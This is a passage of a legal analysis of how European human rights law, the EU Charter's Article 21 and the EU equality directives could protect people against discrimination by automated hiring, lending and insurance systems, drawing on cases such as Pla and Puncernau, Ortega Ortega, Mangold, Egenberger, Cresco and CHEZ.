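In 1939 Carolina Pujol Oller, a widow in Andorra, made a will leaving her estate to her son on the condition that he leave it to "a son or grandson of a lawful and canonical marriage". She died in 1949. Her son married in church, and in 1969 he and his wife adopted a boy, Antoni. When the son died in 1996, he left his wife the use of the property for life, after which it would go to Antoni. Two of Carolina's great-granddaughters sued, arguing that an adopted child did not meet the will's condition.

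The first court ruled for Antoni and his mother, but the High Court of Justice ruled against them in 2000. It reasoned that adoption had been almost unknown in Andorra when Carolina made her will, so she could not have meant to include adopted children. The Constitutional Court refused to intervene because it considered that any discrimination came from Carolina, not from a public authority.

In *Pla and Puncernau v. Andorra* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that national courts have a wide margin when they interpret something as private as a will, but said it could not "remain passive" where a court's reading of a private document was unreasonable, arbitrary or "blatantly inconsistent" with the prohibition of discrimination. Carolina's will could have excluded adopted grandsons but did not. The High Court had added the exclusion itself, so Andorra had violated Article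 14 together with Article 8. The judges also thought that a court reading a will 57 years later could not rely only on the social attitudes of 1939.

Two judges dissented. One, in an opinion that Lexploria reproduces, pointed out that people make wills precisely to "discriminate between potential heirs". The other thought that the state must normally give effect to a private will even if the distinction it makes has no reasonable justification. These are good arguments for respecting a clear will, but they are less convincing where the will is silent, because the court then has to choose a meaning, and that choice is an act of the state.

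The judgment is not quite a typical positive obligation case. The Court expressly said that Andorra had not breached any positive obligation to ensure respect for family life, and that the only question was how its courts had interpreted the law. In *Ortega Ortega*, however, the Court cited the judgment as part of its case law on positive obligations in relations between private individuals.

The Andorran case will seldom help someone who objects to a model's score, because a judge can't choose between interpretations of the model's weights as with a text. It is more useful when software applies the words of a contract. Suppose an insurance policy covers "the policyholder's children", and the insurer's software rejects a claim for an adopted daughter. If a national court upheld the rejection because the insurer must have meant biological children, the family would have a strong complaint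 in Strasbourg. If the policy explicitly excluded adopted children, the family would have to challenge the law that allowed the exclusion.

### How much choice states have

States must provide protection that works, but they can largely decide how. In the Greek case, the Strasbourg Court looked at 30 European countries and found that seven had specific laws against HIV discrimination at work, while the other 23 relied on general rules about disability or health. The Court did not require Greece to pass a special law. By the same logic, a state does not need a special law on hiring algorithms if its ordinary equality law can deal with them.

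The Court also avoids deciding the dispute between the employer and the employee. In the Spanish case, it said it could not speculate about whether a proper weighing of the facts would have led the courts to annul the dismissal. Spanish law lets people ask for a final judgment to be reopened after a ruling from Strasbourg, but the ruling does not stop a Spanish court from upholding the dismissal again with better reasons. The Court went further in the Andorran case, where it rejected the national court's reading of the will and gave its own.

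This restraint can leave applicants with little compensation. Ortega Ortega claimed nearly €982,000 for lost earnings and received €12,000 for non-financial harm. Each docker received €2,500 and nothing for lost wages, because the Court could not tell whether they would have kept their earnings if a Russian court had examined their complaint properly. Someone rejected for a job would be in a similar position, since nobody knows whether she would otherwise have got it.

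An international court can reasonably be cautious about private disputes, because it has not heard the witnesses and the company is not there to defend itself. But when a duty is mostly about procedure and reasons, a national court can meet it by writing a more careful judgment. The duty therefore helps a claimant more if the national court refused to look at her evidence than if it looked and was not persuaded.

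### From a claim against the employer to a complaint against the state

Before the woman can complain in Strasbourg, she has to give the national courts a chance to put things right. This is the rule on exhaustion of domestic remedies. In her case it would work roughly as follows:

1. She sues the employer for sex discrimination under national equality law.
2. In the same claim, she relies expressly on Article 14 together with Article 8, and asks for what she needs to prove her case, such as an order that the employer disclose how the system scored men and women.
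3. If she loses, she appeals as far as she can and repeats the Convention argument each time, including in a constitutional complaint if her country has one.
4. Within four months of the final decision, she applies to Strasbourg against the state.

The claimant argues in the national courts that the employer ranked her lower because she is a woman. If she then takes the case to Strasbourg, her complaint changes, and she might argue that the national courts dismissed her claim for lack of proof after refusing to order the employer to produce evidence.

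Gareth Lee lost his case because he left out the Convention argument. In 2014 he ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" from a Christian-run bakery in Northern Ireland, and the bakery refused to make it. He sued under local laws against discrimination in the supply of goods and services. As Foster recounts in *The 'gay cake' case before the European Court Human Rights*, Lee won in the lower courts, but the UK Supreme Court ruled that the bakery had not discriminated against him on grounds of sexual orientation because it objected to the message, not the customer.

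Lee then complained to the Court in Strasbourg under Articles 8, 9, 10 and 14. In January 2022 the Court declared the complaint inadmissible by a majority, and the decision is final, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gay-marriage-cake case declared inadmissible by ECHR* (2022). The British government had pointed out that he could not identify "one direct reference to his Convention rights" in his arguments to the national courts, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Gay marriage-cake case declared inadmissible by Strasbourg Court* (2022) reports. Lee replied that the local laws existed to protect those rights. The Court answered that, even if that were true, those laws protected consumers only against discrimination in access to goods and services, not their rights under Articles 8, 9 or 10. New Law Journal quotes the Court as saying that his Convention rights "should also have been invoked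 expressly".

This is hard to reconcile with *Ortega Ortega*, where Spain objected that the applicant had never mentioned Article 8 in the Spanish courts. The Court rejected the objection because she had always argued that her dismissal was a reprisal for a discrimination claim, and had therefore raised the complaint "at least in substance". One difference is that the bakers had relied on their Convention rights throughout. Lee wanted the courts to weigh his rights against theirs, but he could hardly complain that the courts had ignored rights he had not mentioned.

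The woman should follow the stricter rule. Her national equality claim resembles Lee's, since it rests on a discrimination statute rather than on private life. Her employer may also rely on its own rights, for example by arguing that disclosing the scores would reveal trade secrets. Adding a paragraph on Articles 8 and 14 to her first claim would take very little effort, and she could lose the whole case without it.

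If she wins in the national courts and receives proper compensation, she will normally have no complaint left to bring to Strasbourg. She may still have one if she wins only in part. The dockers won several national cases about particular measures and still succeeded in Strasbourg, because no national court had dealt effectively with the discrimination as a whole.

The ambit of Article 8 is still the biggest difficulty for a woman rejected for one job by a system that nobody else knows about. She can show none of the facts that the Court relied on in the Spanish case, which were the applicant's more than twenty years with the company, her almost five years of unemployment and the damage to her professional reputation.

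### Failings that could breach the duty when software decides

Judging by its list of selected discrimination cases, the European Court of Human Rights has not yet decided a case about discrimination by a company's automated system. Two cases on the list concern recruitment, but both were about public posts and neither was about software. One is the case about the Spanish police force's age limit. In the other, *Bakradze v. Georgia* (2024), a former judge complained that the courts had not properly reviewed her claim of discrimination in competitions for judicial posts. The analysis below therefore applies the older cases by analogy.

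A state would be most likely to breach its duty if its law or courts gave the woman no way to bring a claim. This could happen if judges treated the software's output as nobody's decision, so that neither the employer nor the provider was responsible for it, or if they insisted on proof of intent. Her situation would then be much like that of the dockers, who could not get any court to apply a clear ban on discrimination.

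The argument is weaker for people whom no equality law covers, such as a borrower rejected because of an unusual typing rhythm. *Redfearn* shows that a state may have to extend its law to a new ground, but that case concerned political opinion, which Article 11 supports more strongly than any Convention right supports typing rhythm. The Court would probably let national parliaments decide whether to cover such grounds.

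Suppose the woman can sue, but the employer refuses to explain how the system works, the national court refuses to order disclosure, and she loses for lack of proof. She has had a hearing, but without that evidence she had almost no chance of winning. The European Court has said that the right to sue must come with real and effective protection, and that the Convention protects rights that are effective and not "illusory".

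The union cases offer some support for this. ETUC's *Case of Zakharova and Others v. Russia*, a summary by the European Trade Union Confederation of a 2022 judgment, reports that the employer had to justify the dismissals once the employees had made an initial case, because an employer usually controls the evidence. In the Spanish case, the government argued that Ortega Ortega could have asked the domestic court to order the company to produce the pay figures, and the Court agreed that this was relevant. A state that makes this argument would struggle to defend its courts if they refused to obtain such evidence when employees asked for it.

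The employer and the provider will argue that the model is a trade secret and that the other applicants' CVs are private. A court has to take both points seriously, as the Spanish courts had to protect the privacy of the other department heads. It could let an independent expert test the system, or order the disclosure of only the average scores of qualified men and women. If it rejected every form of disclosure without considering these options, the woman could argue that it had not weighed her interests against the company's. No Strasbourg judgment has yet required this kind of disclosure, but doing so would be a fairly small extension of the existing cases.

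**No competent authority.** A complaint that the state has no public body able to inspect hiring software would probably fail on its own, because the Court lets states choose how to protect people from discrimination, and a state could reply that its courts are enough. In the Russian case, however, the Court considered "the totality of the measures" the state had taken, so a missing authority could count alongside other failings. One applicant cannot test a system on thousands of CVs, and a single rejection is very little evidence of how the system treats women in general. If the courts cannot order tests either, nobody can find out whether the system discriminates.

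The complaint would be stronger if the authorities existed but each referred her to another. The data protection authority might say that discrimination is the equality body's responsibility, and the equality body might reply that it has no power to examine software. The dockers faced a similar problem when the civil courts told them that only criminal proceedings could establish discrimination and the prosecutors refused to start any.

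These failings are more serious together than separately, because a state may not need a specialised authority if its disclosure rules are strong, and may be able to defend weaker rules if it has an active authority.

### The Council of Europe's texts on AI

Two recent Council of Europe texts deal with such failings more directly than the case law does, but neither gives the woman a new right to complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

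| Text | Whom it binds | What it covers | How the woman could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the Convention | All 46 member states | Protection against discrimination within the ambit of Convention rights | Complaint in Strasbourg after the national courts |
| Recommendation on equality and AI (2026) | Nobody | Detailed advice on prevention, evidence, remedies and supervision | As an argument about what Article 14 requires |
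| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Parties that have ratified it, once it is in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | As an argument in a national court; it creates no court of its own |

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* on 4 March 2026. It is addressed to governments and covers both public and private providers and deployers. According to its preamble, a system can comply with all the laws on AI and still discriminate. An employer should therefore not treat a compliance certificate as a defence to a discrimination claim.

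The wording is stronger in some paragraphs than in others. Governments "should establish" duties for providers and deployers to keep records and to explain the system's role in a decision to the people affected. Providers and deployers should also have to make information about the decision criteria and training data available to authorities and, where appropriate, to those people. Access to information should be good enough to "effectively redress information asymmetries" between the people affected and the companies. If the woman's country followed this advice, she would know that software had ranked her and roughly what information it had used.

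Governments should also give victims access to proceedings that can lead to effective sanctions and to compensation for both financial and other harm. The recommendation only encourages them to provide free legal aid and fast interim decisions in urgent cases, and says they should "consider" collective claims. Collective claims would be very important here, because it is hard to see a pattern of discrimination from one woman's rejection alone.

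Under the text, governments should assess whether their existing liability rules work for AI. Where appropriate, they "may assess the possibility of introducing strict liability" for providers and deployers whose systems cause discrimination. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if it was not at fault, for instance because it had tested the system carefully and found nothing wrong. A government that considers strict liability and rejects it has still followed this suggestion, as long as its other rules are clear and effective.

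Strict liability would also solve only part of the woman's problem. She would not have to show that the employer or the provider had been careless, but she would still have to show that the system had discriminated and that this had harmed her.

The paragraph on evidence helps her more. Under it, governments should apply their existing rules or consider new ones, including rules that shift the burden of proof to the company. It mentions in particular cases where someone alleges that the provider or deployer took no measures to prevent bias, and cases where a company has not complied with a duty to disclose information. Shifting the burden in the second kind of case would give companies a good reason to disclose, because a company that stayed silent might have to prove that its system was fair. But the paragraph leaves governments free to keep the rules they have.

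Equality bodies should have the staff, money and technical support to supervise the use of AI. Where appropriate in the national system, they should be able to go to court for victims or in their own name. Governments should consider giving them the right to obtain information and test systems, which would help the woman most. Governments may also let these bodies decide complaints themselves. A Council of Europe committee plans to collect examples of good national practice by 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*.

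The recommendation is not binding, but non-binding texts can influence how the Strasbourg Court interprets the Convention. In the Greek case, the Court cited an International Labour Organization recommendation on HIV as part of a growing body of international rules. In the Spanish case, it drew on the European Social Charter and EU directives when it held that states must protect employees against reprisals, which Önder sees as a basis for a higher standard of protection. The woman's lawyer could cite the 2026 recommendation in the same way to argue that European states now expect people to have access to information about automated decisions. The argument would be weakest on strict liability, because the governments agreed only that each of them might consider it.

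The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, unlike the recommendation, is a treaty and creates binding duties. Under its Article 3, a party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies such as the woman's employer or take other measures, but either way it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change its declaration later.

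A state must therefore do something about companies, but it has a lot of freedom in choosing what. A government could declare that its existing equality and data protection laws are its appropriate measures. It would then be up to the Conference of the Parties, where the parties review one another's progress, to assess whether those laws are adequate, not up to a judge hearing an individual complaint.

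Article 10 requires parties to make sure that activities involving AI systems respect equality, also between women and men, and comply with the bans on discrimination that international and national law already impose. They also undertake to take or keep up measures against inequality, in line with their existing human rights obligations. Because it refers to existing law, Article 10 creates no new definition of discrimination and no new protected grounds. It would oblige the woman's state to ensure that its ban on sex discrimination works when software ranks the applicants. Article 14 arguably requires this already if her case falls within its ambit.

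The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU was among the first to sign. Signing alone does not oblige a party to carry out these duties. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have agreed to be bound, and it then binds only the parties that have ratified it. The woman can therefore rely on it only if it is in force and either her own country has ratified it, or the EU has and the matter falls within the EU's powers.

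## When the EU Charter binds companies directly

Under the Council of Europe's treaties, the woman can at most bring a complaint against her state. EU law can offer her more, because the Court of Justice has let people rely on Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against a private employer. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds "such as" sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age.

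Article 21 does not depend on another right, so she would not have to show that a job application is part of her private life. She would still have to show that her case falls within EU law, which is easy for a job applicant because an EU directive covers sex discrimination in recruitment by private employers.

### How Article 21 relates to Article 14

Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. The Charter's official explanations, reproduced in *Article 52* by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), list the corresponding rights. The list includes private life, property and freedom of expression, but not Article 21 of the Charter. According to the explanation reproduced in FRA's *Article 21*, that provision draws on Article 14 of the Convention and "applies in compliance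 with it" in so far as the two correspond.

The drafters probably left Article 21 off the list because it overlaps with Article 14 only in part. Article 14 applies within the ambit of Convention rights and Article 21 within the field of EU law, and many disputes fall within only one. Where both apply, the Strasbourg cases set a minimum because, under the explanations, protection cannot fall below the Convention's level. For example, a judge who applies Article 21 to a ranking system could not ignore indirect discrimination, which the Strasbourg Court recognised in *Biao*.

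But this minimum concerns what counts as discrimination. It cannot settle whether Article 21 binds companies, since Article 14 does not bind them.

### Why companies seem to fall outside the Charter

The Charter's wording counts against the woman. Article 51(1), quoted in FRA's *Article 51*, addresses the Charter to EU institutions and to member states "only when they are implementing Union law", and doesn't mention private parties. According to the explanation of Article 21, which is more explicit, the article does not lay down "a sweeping ban of discrimination" and covers only discrimination by those institutions and states. The explanations are not law, but Article 52(7) requires courts to give them due regard.

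The Court of Justice has held for decades, and repeated in 2022, that nobody can rely on a directive itself against a private party, however precise the directive is. Employees have nevertheless won several cases there when their state's law allowed something that an equality directive forbids, even though the directive binds the state but not a private employer, and the Charter seems to do the same.

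### From *Mangold* to *Cresco*

In June 2003 a German lawyer, Rüdiger Helm, hired Werner Mangold, aged 56, for eight months. German law restricted fixed-term contracts but lifted the restrictions for employees aged 52 or over, and the contract gave Mangold's age as the only reason for the fixed term. Mangold sued. The German government told the Court of Justice that the dispute was contrived, because Helm had publicly argued that the rule was unlawful, but the Court still answered the questions referred to it.

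The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 22 November 2005* accepted the rule's aim of helping older unemployed people find work. But the rule covered everyone over 52, including people who had never been unemployed, so it went further than necessary. Germany still had until December 2006 to implement the directive on age discrimination, but the Court held that the ban came from international instruments and the constitutional traditions common to the member states, rather than from the directive. This made it a general principle of EU law, and national courts had to set aside any national rule that conflicted with it. The ruling helped Mangold greatly, because Helm could no longer use the age exemption and the contract excluded every other reason for a fixed term.

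There was little evidence of a common tradition. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted *Mangold* in 2010, Judge Landau pointed out in a dissent that only two of the fifteen member states of the time had a constitutional ban on age discrimination (Verfassungsblog, *Double-Layered Horizontal Effect*, 2026).

Seda Kücükdeveci had worked for the company Swedex since she was 18. When it dismissed her at 28, it gave her one month's notice instead of four, because German law ignored any service before the age of 25, as Gasteen explains on the news site EUbusiness. In January 2010 the Court of Justice again told a German court to set aside a national rule, which let Kücükdeveci claim notice for all ten years of her service. The Charter had become binding by then, and its Article 21 prohibits age discrimination. The Court mentioned that article but still relied mainly on the general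 principle against age discrimination.

*Dansk Industri* (2016) concerned an employer that had relied on a clear national law. A Danish company, Ajos, dismissed Karsten Eigil Rasmussen in 2009, when he was 60, and refused him a severance allowance that Danish law withheld from certain employees with a pension. The Court of Justice held that a national court must disapply such a law if it cannot interpret the law to comply with EU law. Legal certainty, the employer's legitimate expectations and the possibility of suing the state for damages do not remove this duty, according to a summary by the training project Judging the Charter.

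The heirs still lost, because Denmark's Supreme Court held that the Danish law on accession to the EU had not made unwritten principles binding between individuals. It added that Charter rights, including Article 21, were not directly applicable in Denmark either. If the woman had applied for a job in Copenhagen, she could not have counted on the rest of this case law.

The Court of Justice relied on Article 21 itself in *Egenberger* (2018). In 2012 Vera Egenberger applied to a German Protestant organisation for a fixed-term post. The work was to write a report on Germany's compliance with the UN convention against racial discrimination, as McCrea explains in *Salvation outside the church* (2018). The organisation rejected her because she belonged to no church. German law let religious employers require membership for any job, based on their own view of themselves.

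In the passages quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-414/16 / Judgment* (2018), the CJEU held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter is "sufficient in itself" to give people a right they can use against each other in a field covered by EU law. It compared Article 21 to the treaty bans on discrimination and cited *Defrenne*, the equal pay case. It also relied on Article 47, the right to an effective remedy, because judges must be able to check a church's claim that a job requires a believer.

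Germany's Federal Labour Court then set aside the German exception and ruled for Egenberger. In September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the organisation's complaint against that ruling, finding that the labour judges had given too little weight to religious self-determination. But it accepted that Article 21 applied between the two sides and approved its use to set aside the exception. The remaining dispute was about how to balance their rights.

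The largest step came in *Cresco* (2019), a dispute over €109.09. Austrian law made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of certain churches, and gave them extra pay if they had to work. Markus Achatzi, who belonged to none of them, worked for a private detective agency that day in 2015 and wanted the same extra pay, as Law & Religion UK's *Good Friday holidays and discrimination* (2019) and McCrea (2019) report. Setting the law aside would not have helped him, since it would only have taken the benefit away from his colleagues. The Court of Justice instead held that, until Austria changed the law, private employers had to give their other employees the holiday as well, "subject to certain conditions" (Court of Justice press release, *Judgment in Case C-193/17*, 2019). Employees who wanted extra pay for working that day had to have asked for the day off first and been refused. Achatzi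 had not asked, so the Austrian Supreme Court later dismissed his claim.

In *Cresco*, the employer had to do something that no Austrian statute required. Maliszewska-Nienartowicz, in *Reaffirmation of the direct horizontal effect of the general principle of non-discrimination*, contrasts this with the earlier cases, where the principle had only an "exclusion effect", meaning that it removed a national rule.

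On 17 March 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber decided another dispute about a church employer, *Katholische Schwangerschaftsberatung v JB*, which also came from the German Federal Labour Court (ISDC's *EU News*, 2026). In April 2026 the Court found that Hungarian restrictions on content for minors discriminated on the grounds of sex and sexual orientation, contrary to the Charter, but the defendant in that case was a state (Agence Europe's *Hungarian law stigmatising LGBTIQ people is violation of EU law*). Neither case was about automated decisions.

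### A Charter right without this effect

In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court of Justice refused to give the same effect to Article 27 of the Charter, on workers' right to information and consultation. French law conflicted with a directive by leaving some subsidised workers out of the headcount that decides whether an employer must accept staff representation. But the Court held that Article 27 was not enough to give anyone a right, either by itself or combined with the directive.

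Article 27 guarantees information and consultation only "in the cases and under the conditions provided for" by EU and national law, so an employer cannot tell from it whom to consult, when, or about what. Article 21 is clear enough for an employer to know that it must not reject someone for being 50, though it may not know every exception. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it left the losing side badly off. The alternative was to claim damages from the state, and *The Horizontal Effect of the Charter* (Frantziou, 2020) argues that this would have failed in the French courts because the loss of consultation cannot be quantified.

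The Court held in *Bauer* in 2018 that the right to paid annual leave binds employers. This corrected the view, which some lawyers had taken from the earlier judgment, that social rights never bind them.

### The conditions

A person can rely on a Charter right against a company if:

1. the matter falls within EU law, usually because a directive governs it;
2. the right is sufficient in itself, without further legislation to fill in its content;
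3. the national court cannot interpret national law to comply with EU law.

The Court often adds that the right must be "mandatory". In *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation*, Costamagna and Grossio (2026) find that this requirement has never decided a case. They also stress that the particular provision the claimant wants to enforce must be closely linked to the particular Charter right, and that a mention of the Charter in the directive's preamble is not enough.

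In all five cases from *Mangold* to *Cresco*, the company relied on or followed a national law that discriminated. The Court has not used Article 21 in this way against a company that discriminated on its own initiative where national law did not address the matter. The wording of *Egenberger* is broad enough to cover such a case, but a company could argue that the Court has only corrected legislation.

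### An age limit in a ranking system

Suppose the employer's recruiters set the ranking system to discard every applicant over 45, and it automatically rejects a man of 50. EU law applies because the directive at issue in Mangold covers private employers' selection criteria. Article 21 of the Charter by itself gives him a right against age discrimination that he can invoke against the employer. The outcome then depends on national law.

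In most EU countries, he could sue under the national ban on age discrimination and would need the Charter only to support his reading of that ban. The same is true of the woman, but if the national ban on sex discrimination had a loophole, she could also rely on Article 21. The cases above concern age and religion, but it would be very odd if sex had weaker protection, given that *Defrenne* extended the ban on unequal pay to contracts between individuals.

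The man needs Article 21 if a statute lets employers set maximum ages for office jobs. The judge would first try to read the statute narrowly. The directive allows a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement, so the judge might limit the statute to posts where one of those reasons applies. If the wording made that impossible, the judge would probably set the statute aside under *Mangold*, because it would make age the only criterion, regardless of the labour market or the applicant's own situation. The ordinary ban on age discrimination would then apply to the employer.

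The legal position is the same whether software applies the limit or a recruiter discards the same CVs by hand.

### A lender's model that disfavours a religious group

A bank's model might give Muslim applicants lower scores than other people with similar finances. It has no data on religion but uses first names and spending patterns. *Egenberger* established that people can rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination against private parties without further legislation, so the difficult condition to meet is that the case must fall within EU law.

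The directive in *Egenberger* covers work, not loans. The EU has the power to legislate against religious discrimination in other areas, but that power alone does not bring a subject within EU law, and under Article 51(2) the Charter cannot extend EU law's reach. The borrower therefore needs an EU rule that covers lending.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting a loan do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. The national laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Someone who wants a loan for a new kitchen therefore has a good argument against discriminatory conditions. If the state has implemented the directive properly, she can sue under national law, and if it has not, she can try to combine the directive with Article 21.

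A baker who wants a business loan is not a consumer, so this directive doesn't help him, though the same model may have scored him in the same way as consumers. He could argue that EU data protection law governs the model because it processes his personal data. But his complaint is that he was refused a loan because of his religion, and the close link that Costamagna and Grossio describe would be hard to show. He would probably have to rely on national law.

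Even the kitchen buyer faces two uncertainties. First, the national rules in the earlier cases used age or religion openly, while the bank's model uses proxies. The Strasbourg minimum helps her on this point because Article 14 covers indirect discrimination. Second, if no national law authorised the bank's scoring, there may be no law for a court to set aside. She would then need a ruling like *Cresco* that creates a duty for the bank.

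### Criticisms and replies

*Mangold* angered many lawyers. In 2008, Roman Herzog, a former German president, and Lüder Gerken published an article called "Stop the European Court of Justice", which Frantziou cites as an example of the strong reaction.

Much of the criticism concerns legal certainty. Ajos followed Danish law and learned years later that it should have acted differently. In *Cresco*, Michal Bobek, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court), argued that bills of rights are vague and need legislation to make them workable. He said that using them directly between private parties "opens the door to extreme forms of judicial creativity". He accepted that courts should set the Austrian rule aside, but thought the state should pay for its own mistake. He wanted judges to ask who had caused the discrimination, who was at fault and who had benefited.

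The standard reply is that the employer can recover its loss by suing the state. Frantziou points out that the chances of doing so vary a lot between countries, so this option is of little use to some employers. A better reply is that the method has been reasonably clear since 2018, so a company can now foresee that a court may set aside a national exemption from equality law.

Bobek's questions are good, but they would rarely excuse a company that uses ranking software. Austrian law required the detective agency to treat church members differently. If a statute merely allows age limits, a company that sets a limit of 45 in its software has chosen to discriminate, and it saves its recruiters time by doing so.

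Other critics object that the Court is bypassing its own rule on directives. Costamagna and Grossio, who explore how workers could use the method, themselves call it an "interpretative gimmick". The Court's answer is that the right comes from the Charter and the directive only gives it "concrete expression". This understates the directive's role. As Verfassungsblog explains, the directive both brings the case within EU law and supplies the standard by which the Court judges the national rule. In *Egenberger*, the Court told national judges to take into account the balance that the directive struck between churches and job applicants, which they could not have found in Article 21 alone.

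The rule on directives still applies. The claim about staff representation failed because of it, and so will any claim based on a directive's technical details, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. A claim can succeed when it relies on a ban that employers could hardly have thought exempted them.

The objection based on the text of Article 51 is weaker than it looks, because the treaty article that Defrenne relied on was also addressed to states. Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General in the staff representation case, thought it would be paradoxical if making the Charter binding left people with less protection against private parties than before. The explanations' statement that there is no "sweeping ban" is harder to answer, but the baker's case shows that the ban is limited to situations that EU law covers.

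Frantziou instead criticises the test for depending only on the right and not on who the defendant is. Helm, a lawyer with one employee on a short contract, faced the same test as a multinational would. If an applicant could sue both, a small company that buys a ranking system and cannot inspect it would be in the same position as the firm that built it.

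## What the EU equality directives forbid companies to do

The woman would rely on a national ban on sex discrimination against her employer. That ban exists because of an EU directive, and the judge has to interpret the ban in light of that directive.

The national parliament writes the statute that binds employers, banks and landlords, and decides details such as time limits and the form of compensation. The equality directives set minimum requirements (Parviainen, 2024, *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*), so a state may give more protection but not less.

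### Which grounds the directives cover, and where

| Ground | Employment | Goods and services | Housing | Social protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 |
| Sex | 2006/54 | 2004/113 | 2004/113, if offered to the public | 2006/54 for occupational schemes; an older directive, 79/7, for state social security |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | 2000/78 | **Not covered** | **Not covered** | **Not covered** |

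Suppose a software firm sells an employer and a letting agency the same reliability score, which is lower for people who have spent long periods in hospital. A disabled job applicant can sue under the national law that implements Directive 2000/78. A disabled tenant has no equivalent right under these directives and is protected only if national law goes further than they require.

The European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap on 2 July 2008. It would extend the ban on discrimination for the four grounds in the last row to education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. All the member states have to agree to it in the Council, where national ministers meet, and the European Parliament has to consent. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025) records that the Commission announced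 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but left it off the published list of withdrawals in October. Denmark, which then chaired the Council, hoped for an agreement that December, but in November three states still had general reservations. ILGA-Europe's *EU Commission reverses course on anti-discrimination directive* names Czechia, Germany and Italy as the opponents. The Commission pointed out in a letter to ministers that it had made the proposal a priority for 2026.

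The objections the Council recorded concern national control over education and social protection, the cost of adjustments for disabled people, and countries where regions hold the relevant powers. These have little to do with scoring by companies. One state also wanted to extend a clause that permits certain differences of treatment by age to all four grounds. This could weaken the directive for borrowers and tenants as well, because a company might then be able to justify treating people differently by religion or disability.

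### Why the type of discrimination matters

The directives also define direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected ground, but they allow a comparison with how the company would treat someone else in a comparable situation. The woman can therefore compare her ranking with the one the system would have given a hypothetical man with a similar CV, without having to find a real one.

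As under Article 14, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule or practice is lawful if the company has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary.

A company can therefore try to justify any indirect discrimination, but it can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions written into the law. One exception covers genuine occupational requirements, such as the need for a man to play a male role. Kelly-Lyth (2023) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that clients' preferences are not an occupational requirement. So an employer cannot rank women lower because its clients would rather deal with men. Another exception lets states permit certain differences of treatment by age at work.

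EU law is stricter than Article 14 on this point. A ministry that openly deducted points from women's scores could try to justify doing so before the European Court of Human Rights by giving very weighty reasons. Under the directive, neither a ministry nor a private employer could rely on such reasons unless one of the exceptions applied.

If the woman's claim is for indirect discrimination, the employer has to justify using the system. Saving money is unlikely to be enough by itself. Finding competent staff is a legitimate aim. The German law professor Philipp Hacker has argued that a system that predicts well will usually pass the rest of the test, because human recruiters will seldom be as effective. Kelly-Lyth is more sceptical, because a system can be accurate merely by predicting whom biased managers will promote. She thinks judges could require the employer to explain why the traits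 the system rewards, such as slow speech or playing certain sports, are relevant to the job.

The employer also has to use the least discriminatory option that would work, so if it could reasonably have obtained an equally accurate system with less bias, it should have.

Kelly-Lyth tests this rule on two employers whose managers rate women lower than men. One replaces the managers' ratings with a scoring tool that also rates women lower, but by less. The other, having read about biased algorithms, keeps using its managers' ratings. The first employer can probably justify using the tool, while the second might lose its case. Kelly-Lyth argues that a court is still unlikely to order an employer to use a particular biased tool, because the employer has other options, such as training its managers or giving their ratings less weight. The defence also requires figures, so an employer that has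 never measured how its managers rated women cannot show that the software is an improvement.

National courts can apply these rules to software without special legislation. According to Mezei and Träger's *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, a court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that the rating system of the food delivery company Deliveroo unlawfully penalised riders who were absent because of illness, childcare or a strike.

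### Electricity meters and postcodes

In Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ put its customers' meters on pylons, six or seven metres up. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in Gizdova mahala and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

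In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that Nikolova could rely on Directive 2000/43 because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court but explained how to make it. If CHEZ had introduced or kept the practice because most residents were Roma, it had discriminated directly, even though the high meters affected everyone in the district. There were signs of this. The company had said in other proceedings that it thought Roma made most of the illegal connections, and it offered no evidence of tampering because it considered the problem well known. It had also imposed the high meters on the whole district for years, including people who had never tampered with one.

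If the practice was only indirectly discriminatory, CHEZ would have to show that it could not protect the network in a less harmful way. Even then, the practice might be disproportionate, because it stigmatised the residents and stopped them from checking their bills.

An insurer's model that uses postcodes can have the same effect as the high meters. If the insurer's staff add a surcharge for a district because they associate Roma with fraud, the insurer discriminates directly. If the model learned the surcharge from past claims and nobody thought about Roma, a court would more likely find indirect discrimination. The insurer would then have to explain why it charges careful customers more because of their neighbours' claims when it could use each customer's own record.

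Nikolova's case can also help businesses, since her complaint concerned the meter for her shop. No directive in the table covers religious discrimination against the Muslim baker who wants a business loan. But if the bank's model scored a Roma baker lower because of his ethnic origin, Directive 2000/43 would probably protect him.

### Country of birth in a loan check

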